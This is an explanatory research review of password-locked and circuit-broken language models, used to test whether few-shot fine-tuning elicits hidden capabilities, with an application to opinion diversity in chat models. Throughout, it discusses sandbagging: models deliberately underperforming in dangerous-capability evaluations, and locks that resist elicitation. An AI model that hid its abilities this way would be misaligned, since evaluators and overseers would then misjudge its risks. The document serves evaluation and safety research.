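# Password-locked models as a test of whether few-example fine-tuning reveals latent capability

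## The question and the terms it uses

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further, usually on a small, chosen set of examples. It can bring out an ability the model already had or give it a new one. The two are hard to tell apart from the model's behavior, because in both cases it does badly before fine-tuning and well afterward.

Suppose a chat model favours expanding a city's car-free streets every time someone asks about it. A researcher fine-tunes the model on a few hundred answers to contested questions, written by people who disagree with one another, and asks again. Now some of the model's answers support expansion, some support exemptions, and some support keeping the streets as they are. Did the training release views that the model could already have expressed, or did it supply them? Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied a similar real case in *Diagnosing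 and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, with styles of advice instead of opinions. Chat models tend to respond to personal problems in one reassuring manner, so the researchers fine-tuned a model on the more varied replies that people had written.

If the training brought out views the model could already express, then the model had only tended to express a narrow range, and its developer had left its ability to express a wider one intact. But if the training taught the model these views, they are the views of the few hundred people who wrote the examples, and the model may have nothing comparable on subjects those people didn't write about.

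When a model does badly on a test of a dangerous skill, such as helping with a cyberattack, safety researchers have to decide whether it lacks the skill or has it but the test didn't reveal it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built password-locked models as an artificial test case for this problem. A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a set phrase. Because the researchers know the model has the skill, they can check whether fine-tuning brings it out without the phrase.

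### From base model to small fine-tune

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" That continuation makes sense if the text is a list of quiz questions. The pretraining text also includes writing by people on most sides of most public disputes, so it is at least plausible that a chat model has more views in it than it shows.

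Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as refining the base model for a specific application. Methods vary, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies two core parts, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning based on human preferences. In the second part, people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

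Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a good answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, to make the given answers more probable. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, define the training objective as minimising the average negative logarithm of that probability, and point out that a model free to fit anything would end up giving the demonstrated answer with certainty. When the data contain several different answers to the same prompt, the same objective pushes the model to give each one as often as it occurs in the data. Training on varied demonstrations therefore pushes the model toward varied output, whatever it could do beforehand.

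Anyone who has the weights of a finished chat model can apply SFT to it again, and this second, much smaller round is the fine-tune in the case of the car-free streets. Researchers often run it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the number of parameters that fine-tuning has to train. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. A square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, but if B has four columns and A four rows, the two together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues report that LoRA reduces the number of trainable parameters by up to 10,000 times.

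LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged, but the matrices it adds can store information, so it can teach a model new capabilities as well as elicit ones it already had. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA does as well as training all the weights when the set of demonstrations is small or medium-sized. It also reports that even the smallest possible adapter, with one column in B and one row in A, has about three million trainable numbers on a model with eight billion parameters.

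### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

Greenblatt and colleagues define their terms informally and say they know of no rigorous definitions. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. This can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the format of the answer. A model *possesses* a capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. In their example, translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. A possessed capability is *hidden* from a developer or an auditor who does not know a prompt that brings it out, so it can be hidden from an auditor but not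 from someone who knows the password.

Under these definitions, showing that a model possesses an ability takes only one successful prompt. Showing that it doesn't is much harder, because an untried prompt might work even after a thousand have failed. An ability that appears only after fine-tuning does not count as possessed, even if the fine-tuning took ten examples and a few minutes. Greenblatt and colleagues excluded fine-tuning because they were concerned with users who can prompt a model but cannot alter its weights, and with misaligned models that use their own abilities. They acknowledge that the definition leaves out abilities that users with access to the weights could easily obtain.

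This line is somewhat too strict for the question of whether views are released or supplied, and a wider pair of terms helps. A capability is *suppressed* if the weights still support it but ordinary prompts do not bring it out, and *absent* if the weights do not support it. Elicitation is training that gets a model to show a suppressed capability, and teaching is training that installs an absent one. A skill behind a password is suppressed. So is a skill that no prompt can reach, if most of what it needs is still in the weights and only a small connection is missing.

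The word "support" is the imprecise one in this pair. Suppose a model has learned the doctrines, history and vocabulary of a religious tradition but has never put them together in the voice of a believer. One could call the believer's perspective suppressed, because the model has all the materials for it, or absent, because they have never been assembled. Cases like this suggest that the difference is a matter of degree and depends on how much new information the training has to add. Password-locked models are at the clearly suppressed end of that scale.

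### Three things called opinion diversity

A model can be good or bad at answering as an opponent of car-free streets would, with the reasons such a person would give, and in that sense this is a capability. "Opinion diversity" covers at least three capabilities. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave them the names the field now uses, which are Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. The question about car-free streets comes from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), which uses it to illustrate all three with made-up positions and shares. The positions are to expand the car-free streets broadly, to expand them with exemptions, and to keep current access.

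A model has *Overton pluralism* if its response to the question sets out all the reasonable positions, here all three. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly produces false balance.

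*Steerable pluralism* is a model's ability to answer from a perspective named in the prompt, such as one that gives priority to access for people with limited mobility. The answer must represent that perspective faithfully. A model that responds with a stereotype of disabled people fails, even though it has changed its answer.

A model has *distributional pluralism* if its answers, sampled repeatedly, match how common each view is in a population. If 50% of a city's residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change (the invented shares), the model should give the three positions in roughly those shares, which a single answer can't show. Anyone claiming that a model has this property must also name the population. A model can match a population overall and still misrepresent groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one with 80% support for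 an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two groups still gets the overall figure of 50% right. If a population largely agrees, the model should mostly give one answer.

A model can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a model that lists all three positions when it has space may still choose broad expansion every time a survey format forces a choice. Another may always favour expansion by default but argue the other side well when asked. Dierking and colleagues, who cite evidence that post-training narrows the views models express, distinguish *default collapse*, in which a model's unprompted answers concentrate on one perspective, from *steerability*, the model's ability to take up a perspective that the prompt asks for. A narrow default can be harmless if context overrides it. In their example, an assistant suggests a recipe with animal products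 until it learns that the user is vegan.

Steerability is most directly relevant to whether a fine-tune released views or supplied them, because testing it before any training can answer part of the question. Suppose the researcher in the opening case had first asked the model to answer as a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries. A faithful and well-argued reply would have shown that the model already possessed that view, in the sense used by Greenblatt and colleagues. The fine-tune could then have changed only how often the model expresses the view unasked. In terms of the translation example, naming the shopkeeper is like naming the professional translator, and also listing the shopkeeper's arguments in the prompt is like handing over the dictionary.

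When a model fails to express a perspective on request, Dierking and colleagues use a recognition test to separate "can't" from "won't". They show the model two answers and ask which one expresses the requested perspective. If the model picks correctly but does not give that answer when told to, the result is "won't", and the perspective appears suppressed. If the model fails at both, the result is "can't", but this has two possible explanations. The knowledge may be gone, or the training that narrowed the model may have made it inaccessible to both kinds of prompt.

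Demonstrations can also supply different things for different forms of diversity. For Overton pluralism, a few hundred examples might teach only the format of listing several positions, while the positions themselves come from pretraining. For distributional pluralism, the examples might supply the proportions that the model then reproduces. Evidence that fine-tuning released a latent capability for one form therefore doesn't show that it did so for another.

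### From cheap recovery to suppression

Password-locked models test the inference that if a capability can be recovered with little training, it was suppressed. "Little training" usually means few demonstrations, though it can also mean few trained parameters or little computing time.

The inference from few-example recovery to latent capability draws on a general view of post-training, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the elicitation interpretation. On this view, the base model fixes most of what a chat model can ever do, and post-training draws that potential out. The textbook connects this view with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that training a model into an assistant is largely a matter of teaching style. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough. The inference reverses this reasoning: a small set of examples was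 enough, so the potential must have been there already.

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) argues the opposite. It claims that modern post-training makes the target tasks part of the model's training data, and depends far less on abilities from pretraining than researchers had thought. The argument concerns post-training at very large scale, so it does not show that a few hundred demonstrations can teach much. But it does remove the presumption that all of a chat model's abilities must have come from its base model.

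The converse of the corollary does not follow logically, but a successful fine-tune can still be good evidence that a capability was suppressed. How good depends on how often a small fine-tune recovers a suppressed capability compared with how often it installs an absent one. As an invented example, suppose that the two explanations start out equally likely and that fifty demonstrations recover nine in ten suppressed capabilities. If fifty demonstrations also teach six in ten absent ones, success raises the probability of suppression only from 50% to 60%. If they teach one in ten, it rises to 90%. The fine-tuned model's new answers look the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which case applies.

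Naturally occurring examples are poor for estimating either rate because nobody knows whether the model already had the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues observe that only a few natural cases are known in which a model had a skill and prompting missed it. They also note that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it may be unclear whether it elicits hidden capabilities or re-introduces them. A password-locked model removes this doubt because its builders put the hidden capability there. They can confirm at any time that it is still there by entering the password, and the model's score with the password shows what a full recovery would look like. If fine-tuning without the password falls short of that score, the method has missed a capability the model has. If it succeeds, the builders know how many demonstrations it took.

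This gives the first of the two rates, at least for skills hidden in this way. Measuring the second rate requires giving the same demonstrations to a model that never had the skill.

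## Unlocking a hidden skill with a few demonstrations

Fabien Roger proposed password-locked models in a forum post, *Password-locked models*, as a test of whether evaluations would detect an underperforming model. Roger predicted that fine-tuning on high-quality answers would remove the lock extremely quickly, but the post's experiments covered only reinforcement learning on small models. Greenblatt and colleagues, including Roger, later ran the experiment with fine-tuning on high-quality answers.

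### Building the lock

Locking is supervised fine-tuning on a dataset with two halves. It needs a set of problems and two policies, a policy being anything that produces an answer to a prompt. The strong policy tends to answer well and the weak policy badly. Write P for the distribution the problems come from, x for a problem, y for an answer and p for the password. The locking dataset is then

D = {(x, y) : x ∼ P, y ∼ weak(x)} ∪ {(p + x + p, y) : x ∼ P, y ∼ strong(x)}

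In the first half of the training data, each problem appears without the password and the model learns to imitate the weak policy's answer. In the second half, the password appears before and after each problem and the model learns to imitate the strong policy's answer. Both halves draw on the same distribution of problems, so the model can use only the password, not a problem's subject or difficulty, to determine how well it should answer.

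Greenblatt and colleagues used the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" as the password and found that other choices made very little difference. A model trained only on problems with this sentence and problems with no added text might learn to answer well whenever any extra sentence was present. Adding a wrong password to 80% of the problems in the weak half of the data guards against this. The other 20% had no password. The wrong passwords came from a list of forty, which included "Swordfish are the best fish", chess openings and strings of random characters.

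The weak policy was in most cases a much smaller language model. A small base model often makes no real attempt at a task, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to imitate the strong policy. The locked model therefore learned to write plausible attempts that were mostly wrong. Because these attempts already had roughly the right form, the later fine-tuning could mainly improve their correctness. A model that produced gibberish without the password could have improved a good deal just by learning what an answer looks like.

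Simple prompting also failed to unlock the skill. On mathematics problems, the researchers tried putting up to ten worked examples in the prompt, paraphrasing the password, and using two basic jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training). Only text very close to the actual password raised the score. This is limited evidence, since the researchers made no special effort to make the models resist jailbreaks and consider them a poor fit for evaluating prompting methods. Still, the obvious attempts did not reveal the skill, and even ten good examples in the prompt did not recover it, although training on one could.

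### Models, tasks and scoring

The experiments covered four main tasks.

| Task | Problems | Model that was locked | Weak model | Strong answers | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Same base model, fine-tuned on GPT-4 solutions | GPT-4 solutions |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Same base model, unchanged | GPT-4 solutions |
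| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Same base model, after SFT and preference training | Reference critiques |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers | Correct answers |

The numbers in the models' names are their parameter counts in billions. All of these models are small by current standards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later applied the same technique to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, ten times the size of the largest.

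In the code task, the model writes a program that has to pass tests. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, could solve. MATH is a standard collection of mathematics problems, and the model has to write out its reasoning. For the critique task, GPT-4 introduced an error into a working program and explained it, and the locked model had to find the error. A separate model that represents texts as vectors compared each critique with GPT-4's explanation, and the critique counted as correct if the two were close enough in meaning. The researchers chose the cut-off by labelling fifty critiques by hand, and they call the method imperfect. MMLU consists of exam questions on subjects from virology to law, and the model only has to pick an option.

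The researchers split each task's problems, using 10% to train the weak policy, 40% for locking, 30% for unlocking and 20% for testing. An unlocked model therefore could not score well by memorizing problems used for locking. A model's score was the proportion of test problems it answered correctly when it always chose the most probable next token, averaged over three runs.

To unlock a model, the researchers fine-tuned it on good answers without using the password, updating all the weights instead of using LoRA. For code and mathematics, these answers came from GPT-4 rather than from the strong policy the model had learned to imitate. This reflects the position of an evaluator, who can write or buy good answers but does not know which style would be easiest for the model to produce.

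When there were few demonstrations, the researchers trained the model on them many times. For k demonstrations, with k below 256, they tried 256/k, 512/k and 1,024/k passes and kept whichever gave the best average test score, so they trained on a single demonstration between 256 and 1,024 times. Choosing the number of passes by test score biases the results slightly upward, though a choice among three settings is unlikely to explain gains as large as the ones they found. Locking the model took far more data than the handful of demonstrations that could unlock it. On MATH, the researchers used 40% of the problems, or about 5,000, and sampled a new weak answer and a new strong answer to each problem in each of eight passes, for a total of roughly 80,000 answers.

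### How much came back

A raw score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret without the scores on either side of it. The natural measure is the recovered share:

recovered share = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (ceiling − locked score)

The share of the performance gap recovered is 0 if fine-tuning achieved nothing and 1 if the model does as well without the password as with it. In Greenblatt and colleagues' plots for MATH, the locked model scores about 0.03. The ceiling, which is the score with the password, and the score after 512 demonstrations are both roughly 0.45 to 0.46. Taking 0.45 for the fine-tuned model and 0.46 for the ceiling gives (0.45 − 0.03) / (0.46 − 0.03) = 0.42 / 0.43, or about 98%.

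The same raw score can mean something different on another task. On MMLU, guessing among four options gives 0.25, the locked score is about 0.35, and the ceiling is near 0.6. A fine-tuned model that scored 0.50 would have a higher raw score than the best model on MATH, but it would have recovered only about 60% of the accuracy the lock had hidden.

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. In a talk on the results, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, Krasheninnikov (2024) noted that eight examples restored most of the performance on MATH. MMLU was the exception and needed a few hundred demonstrations.

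The difference seems to come mainly from how much information each demonstration contains. A solution to a mathematics problem runs to many tokens. A weak model would be unlikely to write most of it, whereas the locked model already assigns similar text a high probability when the password is present. Plausibly, the easiest way for training to make the solution more probable is to turn on the strong behaviour without the password, and the effect then extends to every other problem. An MMLU demonstration is a single letter chosen from four options, so it carries at most two bits of information, and three hundred demonstrations carry at most 600 bits. The locked model would have given about a third of these answers anyway, since it is right about 35% of the time. Greenblatt and colleagues add that single letters are easier to memorise, which lets a model fit the demonstrations without changing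 how it answers anything else.

The training settings may also partly explain why MMLU seemed to need more demonstrations. The learning rate for MMLU was a tenth of the rate for the other tasks, so each training step changed the weights less. With 256 or more demonstrations, adding demonstrations also adds training steps, so some of the apparent need for more examples could be a need for more training.

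The number of demonstrations is a poor measure for comparing fine-tunes, because the amount of training signal in each example can vary widely. A few hundred ticked boxes in an opinion survey may provide less signal than a single well-argued essay.

The choice of weak model made little difference to these results. Models locked to imitate Llama-7B, Stable Zephyr 2B or Pythia models of several sizes all needed about the same number of demonstrations to unlock. Models locked to output tokens from a fixed random distribution were slightly harder to unlock, as were small models trained with the lock from the start.

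### Demonstrations that recover only part of a skill

In two cases the score stayed clearly below the ceiling, although the skill was there in both.

The first was code critiques, where scores rose quickly with the first few reference critiques but then stopped well short of the ceiling, even when the researchers used all their demonstrations. The strong policy for this task had gone through preference training after SFT, which made it better than SFT on the reference critiques alone could. When the researchers used the strong policy's own critiques as demonstrations, the score came very close to the ceiling, so the lock had not caused the shortfall. The reference critiques were good, but the model could not imitate them well and was capable of better critiques than it produced by imitating them.

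In the other case, the researchers deliberately replaced the good demonstrations with answers from Llama-7B, which did better than the weak policy and worse than the strong one. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but below the ceiling, often far below it, however many of these answers they trained on. The researchers suggest that the models probably beat Llama-7B because of weak-to-strong generalisation, the tendency of a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers to outperform it. Reproducing all of Llama-7B's particular mistakes may be too hard. But the models still learn to imitate its mediocre answers, and training on more of them only improves the imitation.

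Fine-tuning a password-locked model on answers of intermediate quality might unlock its hidden skill before teaching it to be mediocre, in which case its score would peak partway through training. Greenblatt and colleagues tracked scores during this kind of training and found only a small peak, on MATH with Llama-7B's answers.

An evaluator without the password would have seen the scores level off in both cases, and could easily have taken this for the limit of the model's ability. The researchers apply the point to the AI company Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude 3, which tested for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the earlier model was mediocre at those tasks, the test may have underestimated the newer one. A partial gain from fine-tuning is therefore weak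 evidence that the model can do no better, because the demonstrations may have been poor or in a style the model could not reproduce.

### Transfer from one subject to another

When the demonstrations and the test problems are of the same kind, the model could conceivably have learned something about the task from the demonstrations. That explanation is less plausible when the skill transfers to a different subject. Algebra solutions contain very little geometry, so if training on algebra alone restores the model's ability to solve geometry problems, most of that ability must already have been in the model. General habits such as working step by step could still have come from the demonstrations.

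Greenblatt and colleagues compared fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task with fine-tuning on 512 drawn from the whole task. They divided MATH into algebra, geometry and numbers, and separately by level of difficulty. They divided MMLU into science and technology, biology and medicine, law and business, and a miscellaneous group, and named the group in the prompt so that the model could easily tell them apart. They also ran the comparison on a model locked on both code and MATH.

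On MATH, demonstrations from a single category worked as well as demonstrations from all of them. Transfer between code and mathematics was also strong, which the researchers found more surprising. On MMLU, the result depended on which group the demonstrations came from. These comparisons average over all parts of the task, including the part the model had trained on. When the researchers excluded that part, they still found strong transfer, even with as few as four demonstrations for MATH and code or sixteen for MMLU.

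Using a single password might make it easier for demonstrations on one type of problem to unlock the others, since the model needs to learn only one switch. The researchers therefore trained more models with a different password for each type. The algebra password gave strong answers on algebra problems, but the model learned to treat it as a wrong password on geometry problems and answer them badly. Demonstrations on one type still unlocked the others about as well as before.

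Not all of these locks were strong enough for a fair test. With a separate password for each difficulty level, the MATH model scored about 0.31 without a password, compared with about 0.04 when locked with a single password. Presumably it could not tell the levels apart reliably. Most of its skill was never hidden, so demonstrations had little to unlock. The stronger evidence comes from MATH by category and from code with mathematics, where models with separate passwords scored only about 0.03 and 0.05 when locked.

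The researchers suggest that correctness in general is more salient to the model than correctness in a subject such as biology, even when the training is designed to make the narrower category stand out. The model seems to have something like a single disposition to give poor answers, and demonstrations in one subject weaken it everywhere. The lock also extended to a category that the researchers left out of the locking data, and demonstrations from that category were no more efficient than usual at removing it.

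These results suggest a way to test whether fine-tuning releases views a model already has or supplies new ones. The model could be fine-tuned on some topics and tested on others that the demonstrations don't cover. If its range of views also widened on those other topics, the demonstrations could not have supplied the content directly. The skills in these experiments did return on tasks outside the demonstrations, but those tasks all required correct answers, and views on unrelated topics may have no such common element.

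In one variant of a locked model, the trigger was the problem's language and notation rather than a phrase. The researchers paired problems in English and LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics, with strong answers. They paired problems in Spanish and ASCII-Math, which writes formulas in ordinary keyboard characters, with weak answers that GPT-4 had translated. Fine-tuning the model on a few good solutions in Spanish and ASCII-Math was enough for it to solve new problems in that form. The reverse arrangement gave a similar result.

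The recovered share can't be calculated for this variant because the model never saw a correct solution in the weak format during locking, so there is no ceiling to compare against. Fine-tuning had to connect an existing skill to a format in which the model had seen only bad answers during locking. This still took only a few examples, although it involved a little more than removing a lock.

### Weak answers that raised the score

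As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak policy. The models already gave such answers without the password, so the training should have changed nothing, but it raised the score slightly on two of the four tasks. Oddly, training on a few weak answers sometimes raised the score more than training on many.

The researchers tried several ways of building a lock without this flaw and found a robust one only for MMLU. Their first MMLU model was trained to respond to the password by reproducing the probabilities that Mistral-7B assigned to each option. Training on the correct answers instead made the model much less sensitive to weak examples, so the MMLU model in the main experiment uses an answer key as its strong policy.

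The researchers give two reasons for thinking that the effect explains only a small fraction of the recovery from good demonstrations. The gains were small compared with those from good demonstrations. They were also largest after four times as many passes over the data as the researchers used for good demonstrations, so most of the effect would not have had time to appear in the main experiment. These are good reasons to trust the main result, where the gap is wide, but they are less reassuring for a study that finds a small improvement after many passes over a few examples. Such a study needs a second run on examples that lack the quality it is trying to recover. For opinions, this would mean fine-tuning on equally few answers that all take the model's usual view and checking whether its range of opinions still widens.

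### Training from rewards alone

Researchers may be able to recognise a good answer even when they can't write one to use as a demonstration. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried to unlock models using only a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In one method, expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of the best answers, and the cycle repeated fifty times. This method recovered most of the performance on code and critiques, as did repeated rounds of a preference-training method called DPO, provided the locked model sometimes answered correctly. A MATH model locked to imitate Pythia-1B almost never did, so there was little to reward and the results were worse. When the locked model produced random tokens, the method failed. Roger had seen a similar failure in *Password-locked models*, where small models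 learned to leave out some of the numbers in long sums and reinforcement learning barely improved their accuracy without the password. With rewards alone, a model must produce a good answer before it can learn from it, whereas a single good demonstration shows it an answer it might never produce by chance.

### How the researchers read the results

The experiments were originally about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, for instance to appear less dangerous in an evaluation. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is an effective way to elicit hidden capabilities from current models, but may be unreliable when high-quality demonstrations are missing, for example because the model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations.

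In a forum post accompanying the paper, Roger and Greenblatt, two of the researchers, call the results a "moderate update" against the idea that scheming models, which covertly pursue their own goals, could sandbag effectively on tasks like these. They expect that even for such a model, a hundred optimal demonstrations would probably close 95% of the performance gap on a task as narrow as MATH. They also give reasons why the experiments may be too optimistic. For example, the password-locked models had trained directly on examples of good behaviour, while a scheming model would have to work out good behaviour for itself.

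In the talk, Krasheninnikov called the results only a "slight update" against sandbagging being a serious problem. Krasheninnikov's conference slides from November 2024 describe the update as moderate for tasks with good demonstrations and smaller for tasks where one can only judge the model's answers, so the two descriptions probably don't conflict.

A chat model's narrow range of opinions resembles what Roger and Greenblatt call a benign elicitation failure, in which a model accidentally fails to show what it can do, and is most likely not sandbagging. They thought password-locked models imitate this case less faithfully than they imitate sandbagging, and could mislead in either direction. Fine-tuning might work better on a model that nobody had trained to underperform. But good answers are likely to be much less salient in such a model than in one trained to give them behind a password,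 so it might need many more demonstrations.

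## Locks that fine-tuning opens slowly or only in part

Greenblatt and colleagues suspected that their locks might open easily because they had made them by fine-tuning models to hide a skill the models already had. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning tends to make superficial changes that more training can undo. A skill hidden in another way might take more demonstrations to recover, or might not come back at all within an evaluator's budget. The evaluator could then wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill.

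### Locks present from the start of training

To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues needed models that had never shown the skill without a password. Pretraining full-size language models this way would have cost too much, so they used a toy task that very small models can learn from scratch. The task has 32 simple functions, each of which turns a row of four digits into another. A problem gives a starting row and the functions to apply in order, and the model writes out the result of each step. In their example, the starting row is 1 6 1 8 and the functions are fn3 and fn5. Applying fn3 gives 0 9 0 7, and applying fn5 to that gives 0 0 7 9, so the correct answer is those two rows. Each problem also has a slot for a single-token password.

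The weak policy treats 16 of the 32 functions as if they left the digits unchanged. If fn5 is one of the 16 and fn3 is not, the weak answer to the example is 0 9 0 7 twice, so the first row is right and the second is wrong. If both functions are among the 16, the weak policy copies 1 6 1 8 twice. When a problem's two functions are chosen at random, the chance that neither is among the 16 is about one in four, so a locked model should get roughly three in four of these problems wrong.

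Greenblatt and colleagues locked transformers with 18 million parameters in two ways. Some learned the task and the lock together from scratch, while others first learned all 32 functions and were then locked by fine-tuning. The models locked from scratch needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent. Among the models locked by fine-tuning, those locked with more data were harder to unlock. All the models eventually unlocked, and the number of demonstrations needed was still small overall, so they think the experiment supports their main results.

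A set of demonstrations that fully unlocks one password-locked model may only partly unlock another that has learned the same functions. If a chat model's range of opinions is suppressed, the model is more like those locked by fine-tuning, because the narrowing came after pretraining. That suggests the range would be relatively easy to recover. But the amount of locking data also mattered, and post-training for a released chat model usually uses much more data than any of these locks did.

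### Circuit-broken models

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built circuit-broken models as a harder test case for *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of methods for recovering hidden capabilities. A circuit-broken model is a password-locked model with additional training meant to make the lock harder to break. This training pushes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt) away from their earlier values whenever the password is absent.

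Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which usually means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden capabilities on multiple-choice questions, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended using it wherever possible.

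### A comparison in which fine-tuning did worse than a prompt

In November 2026, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got quite different results on the same kinds of models in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They studied attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and tried switching off those whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when a model was underperforming. They also tested switching these heads off and then training a small number of parameters on correct demonstrations. For comparison, they ran standard methods on Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had locked.

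| Method (accuracy, %) | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted answer opening | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Selected heads switched off | 57.6 | 51.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
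| Selected heads, then trained | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The "prompted answer opening" is a short phrase at the start of the model's reply that commits it to giving the correct answer. It reached 57% on the password-locked base model, compared with 39% for LoRA fine-tuning. On the instruct version, which has had some post-training, it reached 50% and fine-tuning reached 21%. The success of prompting agrees with *The Elicitation Game*, but the poor fine-tuning results do not.

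Niyigaba and colleagues do not report the models' scores with the password, so we can't calculate what share of the locked capability fine-tuning recovered. The ceiling must be at least about 58% for the password-locked base model and 51% for the instruct version, because the models reached those scores with five examples in the prompt.

The low scores suggest that the lock was still working. The password-locked instruct model scored 21% after LoRA fine-tuning and 18% after fine-tuning of all its weights, while guessing would give about 25%. A model without the knowledge would score about as well as guessing, so one that does reliably worse probably retains some knowledge of the right answers and avoids them.

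Le and colleagues found more direct evidence that the models had the capability. By editing activations, without changing the weights, they recovered 94% of the performance gap on the released password-locked base model and 99% on the instruct version. Niyigaba and colleagues would have badly underestimated what these models could do if they had relied on fine-tuning alone.

### Why the demonstrations may have failed

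Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main experiments, on models prompted to underperform. They presumably used the same number for the password-locked models, though they do not restate it. They took the demonstrations from a set of 400 MMLU questions, which they also used to tune every method's settings. They do not report the learning rate or the number of passes over the data.

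Four demonstrations are very few for multiple choice, since the 2024 experiments needed a few hundred for MMLU. So the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

Results on the prompted models also suggest that four demonstrations can be too few. Fine-tuning all the weights of one of them, Qwen3-32B, on four demonstrations gave an average MMLU score of 64%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across five trials. Sixteen demonstrations gave an average of 74%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On the password-locked Mistral base model, the standard deviation was 12 points for LoRA and 17 for full fine-tuning, so the averages in the table probably combine trials that made good progress with trials that made very little. But four demonstrations were not too few for another prompted model, Mistral-24B, which averaged 68% with either four or sixteen.

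Another possible explanation is the kind of answer the lock produces. Greenblatt and colleagues mostly trained their models to imitate a weaker model, which gets some questions right. The Mistral models had learned to give incorrect answers when the password was absent. Fine-tuning might have more to undo in a model that avoids the right answer than in one that imitates a weaker model.

This explanation does not fit the results of Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*. They tested three models, locking each once with a prompt and once with a password. The six locked models averaged 5% on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, so they too were avoiding the right answers. LoRA fine-tuning on 40 correct answers raised the average to 88%, which closed about 95% of the gap to the 92% they averaged when answering honestly. Le and colleagues also found that fine-tuning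 recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on eleven password-locked models. Given the size of the gaps, several of these models must have scored close to zero when locked.

Training a model to answer wrongly therefore can't by itself explain the failure. It may even make each demonstration more useful, because when a locked model is right only 5% of the time, nearly every demonstration contradicts the answer it would have given. For the locked MMLU model of 2024, about two in three did.

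The demonstrations may also have come from the wrong test. Le and colleagues tested the released password-locked models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, which they describe as the models' own data. That suggests Hofstätter and colleagues had locked the models on WMDP, but Niyigaba and colleagues trained them on MMLU questions. The scores in the table come from an unnamed benchmark. The single-run scores all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 370, while the prompted models' scores fit tests of 400, so the questions probably came from a separate set.

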